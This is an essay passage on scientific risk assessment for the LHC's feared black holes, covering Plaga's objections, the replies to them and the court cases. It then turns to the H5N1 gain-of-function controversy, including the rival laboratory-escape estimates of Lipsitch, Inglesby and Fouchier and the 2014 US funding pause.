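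Some physicists blurred this difference. Nima Arkani-Hamed told the *New York Times* that there was a minuscule probability that the LHC would make dragons "that might eat us up". Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, calls this a straw man. Quantum mechanics allows a tiny chance of almost anything, but no critic had relied on that.

A better objection is that the inputs are guesses. Nobody can measure how likely a disaster would be if an argument failed, and people who want a particular answer can choose their guesses to suit, as they could with Posner's dollar values. The formula is therefore a poor way to estimate risk, but it is more useful for showing which number needs work. Johnson reports that at an Oxford conference in 2008, Mangano gave a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that one particular white dwarf would have survived if dangerous black holes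 were possible. No human calculation is reliable to one part in 10⁴⁰, so the risk depends on whether the calculation is right, and an even smaller result would not reduce it.

Ord and colleagues also applied their method to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take reported probabilities at face value, a reported probability of one in a billion still rises to about one in ten million.

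### Plaga's two objections

Rainer Plaga worked for the German government but wrote his criticism as a private individual. In *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (Plaga, 2008), he called Giddings and Mangano's paper excellent and accepted its technical conclusions, but objected that they had left out some possibilities.

They had considered black holes that evaporate at once and ones that never evaporate, and Plaga considered a case in between. In 2002 Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms had published a model with one strongly curved extra dimension, in which a small black hole radiates very weakly at first and more strongly as it gains mass. In Plaga's example, a slow-moving black hole made at the LHC swallows atoms for a few milliseconds until it weighs about a kilogram. Its radiation is then strong enough to hold back more matter, so it stops growing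 and radiates away whatever it still absorbs. The output is about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, equivalent to 12 megatons of TNT every second. Deep in the Earth, this would be more than a thousand times the planet's total geothermal heat output. Near the surface, it would look like a major nuclear explosion at CERN.

White dwarfs would not be evidence against such an object. It would consume the star so slowly that the star would survive well past its present age, and the extra heat would be about one ten-thousandth of what the star already gives off.

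Plaga's other objection does not depend on this model. Giddings and Mangano had assumed that a black hole has at least three times the energy at which gravity becomes strong, because existing theory is reliable only for black holes that heavy. Plaga pointed out that the LHC might make lighter ones too. Nobody can calculate how these would behave, and they might pass straight through a white dwarf. With two extra dimensions, it would be enough for their interaction with matter to be weaker than the theory predicts by a factor of somewhat less than ten.

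He proposed that CERN raise the LHC's energy by a factor of about two at a time and look for signs of danger before each increase, rather than cancel the project. He also wanted CERN to analyse a larger share of collisions than the planned one in ten million, and to be ready to stop the machine at once if something looked wrong.

Most black holes from the LHC would be fast enough to leave the Earth and would take energy with them, so the detectors might show missing energy before the machine made one slow enough to stay. Small steps therefore seem a sensible precaution, though they would not help against a black hole already growing unnoticed over thousands of years, and an alarm would come too late for one that needed only milliseconds.

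CERN later did something similar for other reasons. Soon after the LHC started in September 2008, a faulty electrical connection damaged 53 of its magnet units. CERN then ran the machine at 7 TeV instead of 14, still 3.5 times the previous record, before raising the energy to 8 TeV and then to 13 in 2015.

### The replies

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, answered Plaga within three weeks. They calculated the standard Hawking radiation from a black hole with the radius he had used, about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, and got a tenth of a microwatt. His figure was more than 10²³ times higher, even though he had started from the idea that small black holes radiate less than Hawking predicted. They attributed this to a formula relating mass to radius that does not hold for such an object.

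Plaga replied that he had not used that formula in the way they described. His figure came from Casadio and Harms's model, and using that model was the point of his paper. This clears him of that particular error, but he did not explain why a black hole of that size should be 23 orders of magnitude brighter than Hawking predicted.

Giddings and Mangano gave two further arguments in about a sentence each and said they would explain them in a future comment. They also complained that he had left the word "or" out of a quotation. They did not mention his objection about lighter black holes, and Johnson wrote in 2009 that CERN had still not responded to it. A possible partial response is that cosmic rays would also make heavier black holes, to which the theory does apply, and that white dwarfs would have stopped those, except perhaps the very heaviest.

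Casadio, Fabi and Harms, the physicists whose model Plaga had borrowed, then calculated numerically how a black hole's mass and momentum would change as it moved through the Earth (*Possibility of Catastrophic Black Hole Growth in the Warped Brane-World Scenario*, 2009). In a typical case, it grew for a billionth of a second, reached about 10⁻²¹ kilograms and evaporated after travelling 7 millimetres. They concluded that a black hole could not grow to a catastrophic size in this model.

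Casadio and colleagues' result depends on a critical mass, the point at which a growing black hole starts to behave as it would in ordinary space. The higher this mass, the longer a small black hole lives. They tried values of up to 10,000 kilograms, which they called physically unreasonable. Plaga calculated that growth becomes catastrophic at about 13,000 kilograms. The highest permissible value depends on the distance over which the extra dimension could alter gravity. Experiments allowed distances of up to 44 micrometres, but Casadio and colleagues had mostly used 1 micrometre.

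Plaga was right about this. Casadio and colleagues wrote that the 44-micrometre limit keeps the critical mass far below 1,000 kilograms, but their own formula gives nearly 90,000 kilograms. Plaga made a smaller slip in the same discussion, where he says that 0.3 seconds is 50 times as long as 0.6 milliseconds, when it is 500 times as long. These are the kind of calculation errors that Ord and colleagues had in mind, and both come from papers about whether the Earth was safe.

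Casadio, Fabi and colleagues dealt with the problem better in a second paper, *Theoretical survey of tidal-charged black holes at the LHC* (2009). They found that in the version of the model both sides had used, the extra dimension would alter gravity over far greater distances than experiments allow, so that version can describe only very light black holes. They then examined versions that satisfy the 44-micrometre limit and found that a black hole would "under no circumstances" reach the dangerous stage of growth. *Affect of brane thickness on microscopic tidal-charged black holes* (2010) extended the analysis with the same result. These papers answer Plaga's scenario well, but they do not address his point about black holes too light for the theory.

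Otto Rössler, a German biochemist known for his work on chaos theory, argued from his own reading of general relativity that black holes cannot evaporate and that one from the LHC might consume the Earth within years. Rolf Landua, a CERN physicist, met him in July 2008. Hermann Nicolai, a gravity specialist at a Max Planck institute, then examined Rössler's paper and found the argument inconsistent. Johnson says that physicists otherwise mostly ignored Rössler. Asking an outside specialist was reasonable, and CERN could have done the same with Plaga's second objection.

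### In court

Opponents of the LHC also went to court in several countries, without success.

| Court | Year | How the case ended |
|---|---|---|
| Zurich district court | Filed 2008 | CERN's treaties make it immune from suit |
| European Court of Human Rights | 2008 | Refused interim measures in a short e-mail without reasons |
| US district court, Hawaii | 2008 | No jurisdiction |
| US appeals court, Ninth Circuit | 2010 | Plaintiff had no standing |
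| German Constitutional Court | 2010 | Complaint inadmissible |
| Higher administrative court, Münster | 2012 | Claim rejected, with no reason found to doubt CERN's reports |

Walter Wagner, whose letter to *Scientific American* had helped start the RHIC scare, brought the Hawaii case with Luis Sancho. An American court could not easily exercise jurisdiction over CERN, so the two men sued the US agencies that had helped pay for the LHC. They relied on a law that requires the government to write an environmental impact statement before major federal projects. Even a win would only have delayed the American contribution until the government wrote the statement.

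Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 2008) because she found the American role too small for the law to apply. But she wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists" and suggested that the plaintiffs pursue it through politics.

The appeals court dealt with the case more briskly. In its ruling, reprinted in Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010), the court held that Wagner had shown only a "speculative fear of future harm" and not a credible threat. The judges added that the United States was only an observer at CERN and that nobody had properly served CERN with the lawsuit, so a ruling for Wagner would have changed nothing. The remark about a credible threat touches on the merits, but the court made it without examining any physics.

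The German courts examined the question in more depth. A German citizen living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, feared that the Earth might have less than five years left. She asked the courts to order Germany to use its CERN membership to limit the LHC to energies that older machines had reached, at least until someone had refuted the warnings empirically. Courts in Cologne and Münster refused an emergency order in 2008, and she complained to the constitutional court.

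Germany's constitutional court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010) held that the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act. Science must have "practically excluded" the possibility that research will cause an event of apocalyptic proportions. This standard states a threshold for acceptable risk in words, and it is stricter than anything Brookhaven or CERN had adopted.

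The complainant lost anyway, because the court put the burden of proof on her. She first had to explain coherently how the danger could arise, and the government did not have to refute isolated warnings. The judges noted that even the scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had disproved their models. They reasoned that large-scale basic research would hardly be possible if that were enough to stop an experiment, and that citizens have to bear the doubts that present knowledge cannot resolve.

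The court also limited judges to checking whether the government has assessed the risk responsibly. The government has to consider all defensible scientific views, but it may rely on established knowledge. In practice, Germany could satisfy a very strict standard by citing the prevailing scientific opinion, and the most detailed statement of that opinion came from CERN.

The Münster court's later ruling came closest to a decision on the merits. According to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*, the court relied on CERN's safety reports of 2003 and 2008. Vice's *CERN Is Not Creating World-Destroying Black Holes, Court Rules* quotes the court's finding that there was "no evidence to doubt the correctness of these safety reports". The judges accepted CERN's conclusion without testing the white dwarf argument for themselves.

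### Judging the scientists instead of the physics

A judge cannot check a calculation about white dwarfs, nearly every available expert has ties to the field, and the chance of a mistake is far larger than any tiny probability that an expert offers. In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson therefore proposed that courts examine how scientists produced the safety argument. A judge would ask whether the theory is so new that it might be overturned, how likely the scientists are to have made errors, whether a close community has been too ready to believe its own members, and who stands to gain.

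In his later chapter, Johnson added that bias matters more in longer arguments. No amount of bias will make a physicist conclude that two and two make five, but a long chain of reasoning involves many judgement calls, and bias can affect each one.

Statements from CERN supported his case. Jos Engelen, its chief science officer, told the *New Yorker* in 2007 that officials had instructions to say the probability of disaster was zero rather than very small. After the astronomer Martin Rees put the risk at no more than one in 50 million, Ellis contacted him and obtained a statement in which Rees said he had never made an estimate and did not believe there was any risk. In 2010 Ellis told *Physics World* that the safety reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion", but added that the community had a right to expect CERN to show that its arguments were valid.

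The LHC's construction showed that experts can miss simple errors. One of the magnet units failed in a 2007 test because its American designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces. Four engineering reviews over four years had also missed the problem.

These facts are good reasons to want another opinion, but they are weak evidence about whether the LHC was dangerous. Almost every large experiment has a complicated safety case, a close-knit community and people with careers at stake, so harmless machines would also look suspect under Johnson's test. The test also has no threshold, so two judges could agree on every fact about CERN's culture and still disagree about whether to stop the collider. Judges have biases too, and Johnson himself quotes Chief Justice William Rehnquist's view that they cannot escape the influence of public opinion.

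The preference for simple arguments could also reward people for keeping quiet about flaws. Giddings and Mangano's paper was complicated because they had found a flaw in a simpler argument and tried to repair it. If they had not disclosed the flaw, CERN's case would have looked simpler and therefore better by this standard.

Johnson also suggests comparing what scientists say about their own experiments with what they say about other people's. The physicist Lisa Randall, for example, distrusted financial experts who ignored unlikely events, but accepted the assurances of particle physicists. The comparison is only partly fair, because the financial experts had no evidence like that from white dwarfs. A judge would have to understand the physics to see why that matters, and the test was supposed to make this unnecessary. The test would work best as grounds for ordering an outside review and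 postponing the decision about the machine until the reviewers had reported.

### What running the machines has shown

Ellis told colleagues in August 2008 that the best way to end the argument was to get the LHC working. He said that within a few weeks "we will know that LSAG [CERN's safety group] was right". Johnson objected that in the slow scenarios there would be nothing to see. In the most extreme case that Giddings and Mangano considered, a black hole would need at least 300,000 years to threaten the Earth, and the LHC has been running for less than 20 years.

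Our survival is evidence against the fast scenarios. Plaga's black hole would have become obvious within milliseconds, and an explosion at CERN would have left people elsewhere to report it, at least for a while. The LHC has now run for years at close to its full energy without such an explosion. Survival is weaker evidence against anything that would have killed everyone at once, because nobody would be left to observe it.

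RHIC made its last collisions in February 2026, after more than 25 years. Its STAR experiment reported in 2007 that it had found no strangelets in about 61 million of the most head-on gold collisions. For the types it could detect, this puts the upper limit on production at between a few per million and a few per ten million such collisions. The result fits the Brookhaven panel's expectations but, like the earlier searches, is far too insensitive to test the figure of one in 10⁴⁶.

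The CMS experiment at the LHC has looked for the burst of particles that an evaporating black hole would give off. By 2018 it had found no sign of one, and it had excluded black holes of up to about 10 TeV in some of the models it tested. This search covers only black holes that evaporate, which are the harmless kind. A stable black hole would give off no burst and would show up only as missing energy. But both kinds require extra dimensions that make gravity strong at the LHC's energies, so the failure to find any such effect makes it less likely that the LHC produces black holes at all.

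The question of collider safety will return with larger machines. CERN is planning a Future Circular Collider, about 91 kilometres round, which in its later stage would collide protons at around 100 TeV. The white-dwarf calculation of 2008 covered energies only up to 14 TeV, and at that level its margin in six dimensions was just a factor of two. In 2017 Anton Sokolov and Maxim Pshirkov did a similar analysis for a 100 TeV collider and excluded stable charged black holes, though neutral ones had been the hard case in 2008. CERN does not expect to collide protons in the new tunnel before the 2070s, which gives reviewers more time than in 2008, when they finished a few months before the start.

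## 2011 to 2015: altered bird flu viruses and rival estimates of a pandemic

People sometimes catch diseases in laboratories, and over the past century an influenza pandemic has occurred about every 30 years. Scientists arguing about altered bird flu viruses could therefore use a record of accidents to estimate how likely the research was to start a pandemic. Collider physicists had no such record, because nobody has ever seen a strangelet or a microscopic black hole. The bird flu estimates still differed by a factor of about 40 million.

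The virus was H5N1, a strain of flu that had devastated bird populations. It rarely infected people and did not pass easily between them, but more than half of the few people known to have caught it had died. Experts disagreed about whether it could ever adapt to spread among humans. In 2011 two teams reported altered versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one team, at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both.

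Fouchier's words added to the alarm. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* (2014), he told a conference that a "stupid" experiment had worked, and he called the result "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The virus seemed to be a potential pandemic pathogen, meaning one likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. Someone might use the published papers to make it as a weapon, or it might escape from a laboratory by accident.

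### A review after the experiments

No one outside the two teams reviewed the danger until the viruses existed and the papers had been submitted to *Science* and *Nature*. The US government then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, how much of the papers the journals should publish. According to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The journals were free to ignore this advice. Paul Keim, the board's chair, said in Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* that the worst-case scenarios were "just enormous".

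The journals' editors were willing to consider omitting the details if flu researchers and health officials who needed them could still get them. The government had not found a secure way to share them by March 2012, when the board met again and reversed itself. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to support publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after some corrections.

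In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority wrote that the data might improve surveillance and that censorship could damage international cooperation on influenza. They also no longer believed that the viruses were both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, because one of the researchers had clarified that ferrets infected through the air did not die. The minority concluded from the same Fouchier manuscript that his virus seemed as dangerous as the original, and that the paper would be immediately useful to someone planning harm. The board later conceded in its *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments".

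The board was in some ways a better reviewer than the panel at Brookhaven, because it had not done the research and it published its dissent. But it advised the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the NIH, and it relied partly on unpublished data and a classified briefing that outsiders could not check. Its timing was also much worse, since Brookhaven's panel had reported before the first collisions, while the NSABB could by then prevent only publication. Its members wrote that reviewers should identify such problems early in the research. They wrote only a short passage about laboratory accidents.

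On 20 January 2012, between the board's two decisions, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in work that might make H5N1 more transmissible between mammals. According to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, they were partly following the example of the 1970s moratorium on recombinant DNA research. They wanted time to explain the work's benefits and safety measures, rather than to find out whether it should continue.

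The researchers extended the pause after a meeting at the World Health Organization, and it lasted a year. By October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) were arguing in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that scientists whose governments had approved the work should resume it. Governments disagreed about what was safe. A Dutch commission accepted Fouchier's enhanced version of biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, while Canada's public health agency required level 4 for any H5N1 virus that could spread efficiently among people. In January 2013 the researchers, who had started the pause themselves, declared it over.

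### Four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years

The calculations that followed dealt with accidents. In *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, Klotz and Sylvester (2014) estimated how often laboratory workers became infected. They used data on American laboratories registered to handle "select agents", the dangerous pathogens and toxins that the government regulates most closely. An average of 292 laboratories were registered from 2004 to 2010, for a total of 2,044 laboratory-years. Workers at biosafety level 3 caught four infections in that time, a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory per year.

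The risk grows with the number of laboratories and years. For ten laboratories working for ten years, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰, or 18%.

Klotz and Sylvester's worst case was a 27% chance of a pandemic from ten laboratories over ten years. They took their escape rate from an official assessment of a planned animal disease laboratory in Kansas, which put the chance of an escape at about 70% over 50 years, or 2.4% a year. At that rate, the ten laboratories would have a 91% chance of at least one escape, which they multiplied by a 30% chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic. The result is weak because the Kansas figure was for foot-and-mouth, a livestock disease, and is little guide to how often a worker catches influenza.

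The Kansas assessment is more useful as a warning about revised estimates. The Department of Homeland Security redid it and got 0.11% for the same 50 years, more than 600 times lower than the original estimate. A National Research Council committee objected that the new figure relied on "overly optimistic and unsupported estimates of human error rates".

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the health security specialist Thomas Inglesby took the calculation as far as expected deaths. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, used these factors:

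- A worker catches an infection in 0.2% of laboratory-years.
- The infection leads to global spread in 5% to 60% of cases. A simulation by Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013), in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, had suggested 10% to 20%, and simpler models gave the wider range.
- The pandemic infects 24% to 38% of 7 billion people, as earlier ones did.
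- It kills between 1% of those infected, for a greatly weakened virus, and 60%, close to the recorded rate for H5N1.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest numbers give a 0.01% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year (0.002 × 0.05) and about 17 million deaths if one occurs. The expected toll is therefore about 1,700 deaths per laboratory-year, which they report as 2,000. (They print the pandemic's death toll as 2 million, apparently by mistake, since only 17 million is consistent with their total.) Their highest numbers give a 0.12% chance of 1.6 billion deaths, or about 1.9 million expected deaths. They round down in intermediate steps and report 1.4 million.

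They also used a second record, from the laboratories of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, where workers had caught three infections in 634,500 hours. That rate, about one infection per 100 years of full-time work, raises the estimate to between 10,000 and over 10 million expected deaths per worker-year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons it might be too high or too low. It could be too high because most of this research takes place in laboratories with extra safeguards, and because a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other safety levels, so the true rate at level 3 must be higher than 0.2%. Even the lowest estimate, 2,000 deaths from one laboratory in one year, is far above the upper limit of 120 deaths over ten years that Kent had objected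 to at RHIC.

### Once in 33 billion years

Fouchier objected that these averages ignored the safeguards in his own laboratory. Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, started from the same American record but pointed out that none of the infections involved a virus. Since about 10,000 people a year had access to the laboratories, he put the rate below one infection in 70,000 worker-years, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. He then reduced it three times:

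1.4 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.1 × 0.35 × 0.2 ≈ 10⁻⁷

The 0.1 accounts for airtight cabinets, protective equipment, training and a rule that people handle animals in pairs. The 0.35 accounts for a vaccine that prevents 65% of infections, and the 0.2 for an antiviral drug that prevents 80% if workers take it after an exposure. Ten people had access to the laboratory, so he expected an infection less than once in a million years.

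Fouchier also lowered the estimated chance that an infection would spread. He divided the range of 5% to 60% by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would give off less virus, by another 100 because quarantine would cut the worker's contacts from about 100 people to one at most, and by 2 because the virus was adapted to ferrets rather than humans. This left a chance of between 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplied by the infection rate for ten workers, even the higher figure implies that an infection would spread less than once in 33 billion years. He called this "negligible", given that the Earth is only 5 billion years old.

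The whole gap between the two estimates comes from eight changes:

| What Fouchier changed | Risk falls by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Counts only viral infections (fewer than one instead of four) | 4 |
| Counts 10 workers instead of an average of 34 per laboratory | 3.4 |
| Containment, training and working in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccination | 2.9 |
| Antiviral drug after exposure | 5 |
| Infected worker gives off less virus | 100 |
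| Quarantine | 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets | 2 |
| All eight together | About 40 million |

The first five factors make an infection about 2,000 times less likely, and the last three make spread 20,000 times less likely. The two largest factors are 100 each, and Fouchier had no direct measurement for either.

He did not calculate a death toll, though he thought the one Lipsitch and Inglesby used was unrealistic. Combining their death tolls with his probabilities gives between 0.00004 and 0.05 expected deaths per laboratory-year. Most people would accept that risk for useful research, although even the lower figure is eight times the limit Kent derived from Britain's rule for nuclear waste.

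### Safeguards that fail together

Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), published in the same journal on the same day, disputed nearly every factor in Fouchier's estimate, beginning with the one based on the absence of viral infections. When no infections occur in a given number of trials, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below three divided by that number, rather than one divided by it. Here the limit is 3 ÷ 2,044, or 0.15% per laboratory-year, only slightly below the 0.2% Fouchier wanted to replace. The real limit is higher because many of those laboratory-years involved bacteria. Lipsitch and Inglesby added that workers at high-containment laboratories in several other countries had accidentally caught viruses, and that laboratories often fail to report infections.

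They called the factor of 10 for containment "arbitrary". Dividing by the benefit of vaccines and drugs partly double counted that benefit, because many workers in the American record already had such protection.

A deeper problem with the factors of 100 is that drugs and quarantine help only if someone notices the exposure. In Merler and colleagues' simulation, an escape went undetected 5% to 15% of the time. If only 5% of infections go unnoticed, safeguards that work perfectly in every other case can reduce the chance of spread by a factor of 20 at most. Lipsitch and Inglesby's best guess was that vaccination might still make an unnoticed case about 40% less infectious, which would raise the factor to about 33. Fouchier had assumed a factor of 10,000, so this correction alone makes his estimate of the risk about 300 times higher, although an escape that spreads would still happen only about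 once in 100 million years.

The other safeguards would also have to fail for the risk to get closer to the historical rate, and a single mistake can defeat many of them. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014, staff sent dangerous material out of a level 3 laboratory because they wrongly believed it was harmless. Someone who receives such a sample may be unvaccinated and working without sealed cabinets, and will have no reason to take drugs or go into quarantine. Fouchier answered that these incidents had infected nobody and that he did not see how they affected his calculation. But they are examples of a route to infection that his calculation left out.

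Lipsitch and Inglesby also cited Ord and colleagues on the chance that a safety argument is itself wrong. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that Fouchier's model is wrong, and that, if it is, his laboratory is only as safe as the American average. The overall risk is then about 40,000 times his figure. The accident record gives a reasonable value for the risk if his model is wrong, whereas critics of the LHC had to guess how likely a disaster would be if its safety argument failed.

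Fouchier responded three months later in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"* (2015). He did not revise his estimate, but he conceded that his factor of 10 needed further analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the viruses under study, and that safety measures could not stop someone from deliberately taking a virus out of the lab.

He was replying to Klotz (2015), who had argued in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape* that even Fouchier's infection rate was unacceptably high. Klotz assumed 30 laboratories working for ten years, a 10% chance that an infection would start a pandemic, and 140 million deaths if it did. This came to 14 expected deaths per laboratory per year, and Klotz wrote that no board reviewing research on human subjects would approve a project with that toll.

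Fouchier objected that only slightly more than a handful of laboratories, not 30, did this work. That doesn't change the figure of 14 deaths, because Klotz divided by the number of laboratories at the end. Fouchier's stronger objection was to the 10% chance of spread, which Klotz had used in place of Fouchier's own figures. Using Fouchier's figures reduces the 14 deaths to 0.004 or fewer. Klotz had shown that a very low infection rate isn't enough to make the research safe, but not that Fouchier's whole calculation led to an unacceptable risk.

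Later evidence supports the critics on human error. Fouchier had described his laboratory's equipment in detail, but *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (2026) cites a study of 309 laboratory incidents between 2000 and 2021, 69.3% of which involved procedural errors by staff.

The evidence about spread is harder to interpret. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (2026) counts 70 reported leaks since 1901, of which 56 caused cases in the community. People are more likely to report a leak if it makes someone outside the laboratory ill, so this does not mean that 80% of laboratory infections spread. Fouchier was right that infected workers had rarely passed on their infections, but Klotz and Sylvester attributed the 1977 influenza pandemic to a laboratory. Fouchier replied that nobody knew what had happened and that laboratories at the time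 had limited containment.

### What the research might save

RHIC and the LHC offered knowledge about matter, which is hard to weigh against deaths. Flu researchers said their work would save lives, so supporters and critics could in principle measure both its benefits and its harms in lives.

Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued that H5N1 might become transmissible in nature whether or not anyone studied it, and that the world would be better prepared if scientists knew how that could happen. They expected the research to show health officials which changes to look for in wild viruses, and to help in choosing vaccine candidates. The ferret studies had also shown that a transmissible H5N1 virus was possible, which some experts had doubted. Scientists at the CDC said they had used findings of this kind when deciding to send teams to Cambodia.

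These benefits could be large. If a natural pandemic killed 10 million people every 30 years and the research reduced that toll by 1%, it would save about 3,300 lives a year, more than the lower of Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates for one laboratory. But nobody had shown that the research would have an effect that large.

Lipsitch and Inglesby doubted that the ferret experiments had helped at all. No one had ever identified a pandemic flu strain before its pandemic began, so nobody could tell whether the warning signs found in the experiments improved predictions. The 2009 pandemic virus lacked one of the best-known signs, so officials relying on that sign might have underestimated the virus's danger. Lipsitch and Inglesby also could find no evidence that the experiments had influenced governments' preparations for H5N1.

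They also compared the experiments with other uses of the same money, such as safer flu research, new treatments and better surveillance. The chance of unexpected discoveries does not favour the risky work, because safer research can produce them too. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, drew a similar test from the Nuremberg Code, a founding document of research ethics. Under this test, an experiment that endangers life must offer benefits that outweigh the danger and that no safer method could achieve. The test is demanding but fair, though it counts against the ferret experiments only if safer methods can answer the same questions. Lipsitch and Inglesby admitted that only making such a virus could prove it was possible.

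Fouchier's defence also weakened the case for his experiments, which were supposed to help predict which viruses threaten people. He argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well among people. That lowers the risk, but it also makes the predictions less reliable. Lipsitch and Inglesby imagined that only one in four viruses adapted to ferrets was dangerous to humans. The risk would then fall to a quarter, but three out of four warnings based on the experiments would be false. Fouchier replied to a version of this point by comparing ferrets to mice, which researchers use to learn general principles that they then have to check in humans. This is a reasonable defence of the basic science, but a weaker defence of using the results to warn of particular viruses.

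He also argued that the next pandemic was far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. This argument is open to the same objection as the asteroid test for colliders, and whether the laboratory risk is much smaller depends on whose estimate is right. One natural pandemic every 30 years is a risk of about 3% a year. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) reports that 14 laboratories were doing this kind of work by 2017. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, those laboratories would add between 0.14% and 1.7% a year, and the upper figure is about half the natural risk.

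### Interested parties on both sides

Almost everyone who published a number had already taken a side. Fouchier estimated the danger of his own laboratory, and he disclosed funding from the European Union and the NIH and a patent related to influenza research. Lipsitch and Inglesby had no such laboratory, but they had publicly supported a moratorium. They called for an objective assessment but also wrote that the balance was "evidently unfavorable" for experiments that make avian flu more transmissible. Klotz worked for an arms control organisation and wanted an indefinite pause.

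Lipsitch and Inglesby also disagreed with Fouchier about the burden of proof. They wanted this research to stop until a quantitative assessment had justified it, and noted that the official pause then in force affected only 18 of more than 250 active NIH projects on influenza and coronaviruses. Fouchier wanted to resume at once in any laboratory with safeguards like his. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) recounts that he and Kawaoka supported a statement in 2014 that risks and benefits were "difficult to assess accurately". Fouchier published his estimate of tens of billions of years within months of supporting that statement.

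Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people without a stake in the outcome to direct the assessment, and proposed that "impartial risk assessors" decide how much credit Fouchier's safeguards deserved. The US government had paused its funding in October 2014, and it later hired a contractor for a full analysis. The contractor put the chance that an accident in American research would cause a pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1% a year, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017). That is millions of times higher than Fouchier's estimate for his own laboratory.

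## 2014 to 2017: the American funding pause and the commissioned risk analysis

Three accidents in 2014, none involving gain-of-function research, led to the funding pause that October. In June, the CDC mishandled live anthrax bacteria and may have exposed dozens of its staff. In July, government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s in a storage room on the NIH campus, and the CDC disclosed that one of its laboratories had shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Because these were leading government laboratories, it became harder to argue that good facilities would prevent human error.

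That month a group of scientists including Lipsitch formed the Cambridge Working Group. They wanted researchers to stop creating potential pandemic pathogens until someone produced a quantitative, objective and credible assessment of the risks and benefits. A rival group, Scientists for Science, answered within weeks that research on dangerous pathogens was essential and could be done safely. In a statement that Fouchier and Kawaoka supported, the group said that risks and benefits were hard to assess accurately. The two groups largely agreed that nobody had a reliable assessment, but Scientists for Science thought research should not have to wait for an assessment that might never be reliable.

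### What the pause stopped

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set out the terms of the funding pause on 17 October 2014 in *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause*. The government would not release new money for projects that it could reasonably expect to make certain viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. The pause covered influenza and the coronaviruses that cause severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS).

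Researchers could still study natural strains, as long as they did not expect the tests to make a virus more dangerous. They could also continue computer modeling, work on isolated genes and routine flu surveillance. According to questions and answers that HHS issued in November, work under federal contracts stopped, but the pause was voluntary for privately funded work and for work already funded by grants.

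Lipsitch called the pause "really excellent news" in Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. The article also reported that many researchers were unsure how to proceed. Some apparently stopped work that the pause did not cover because they could not tell whether it was covered.

The pause shifted part of the burden of proof to researchers. The government would not provide new funding while the debate continued, but researchers did not have to prove that their work was safe. The government took responsibility for assessing that, and the pause would end when officials adopted a new policy, whatever the assessment found. A researcher who wanted an exception had to persuade the head of the funding agency that the work was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. This test was based on need, although NIH's infectious disease institute also considered safer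 alternatives and the available oversight when it reviewed individual cases. By the end of 2014, officials had let a few of the influenza and MERS studies resume.

HHS expected the whole process to take less than a year. It took more than three.

### Who ran the review

NIH, which had funded the disputed experiments, also managed the inquiry into them. Its Office of Science Policy administered the biosecurity board (NSABB), supervised two outside contractors and passed information between them and the board, according to a draft by the board's working group, *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016).

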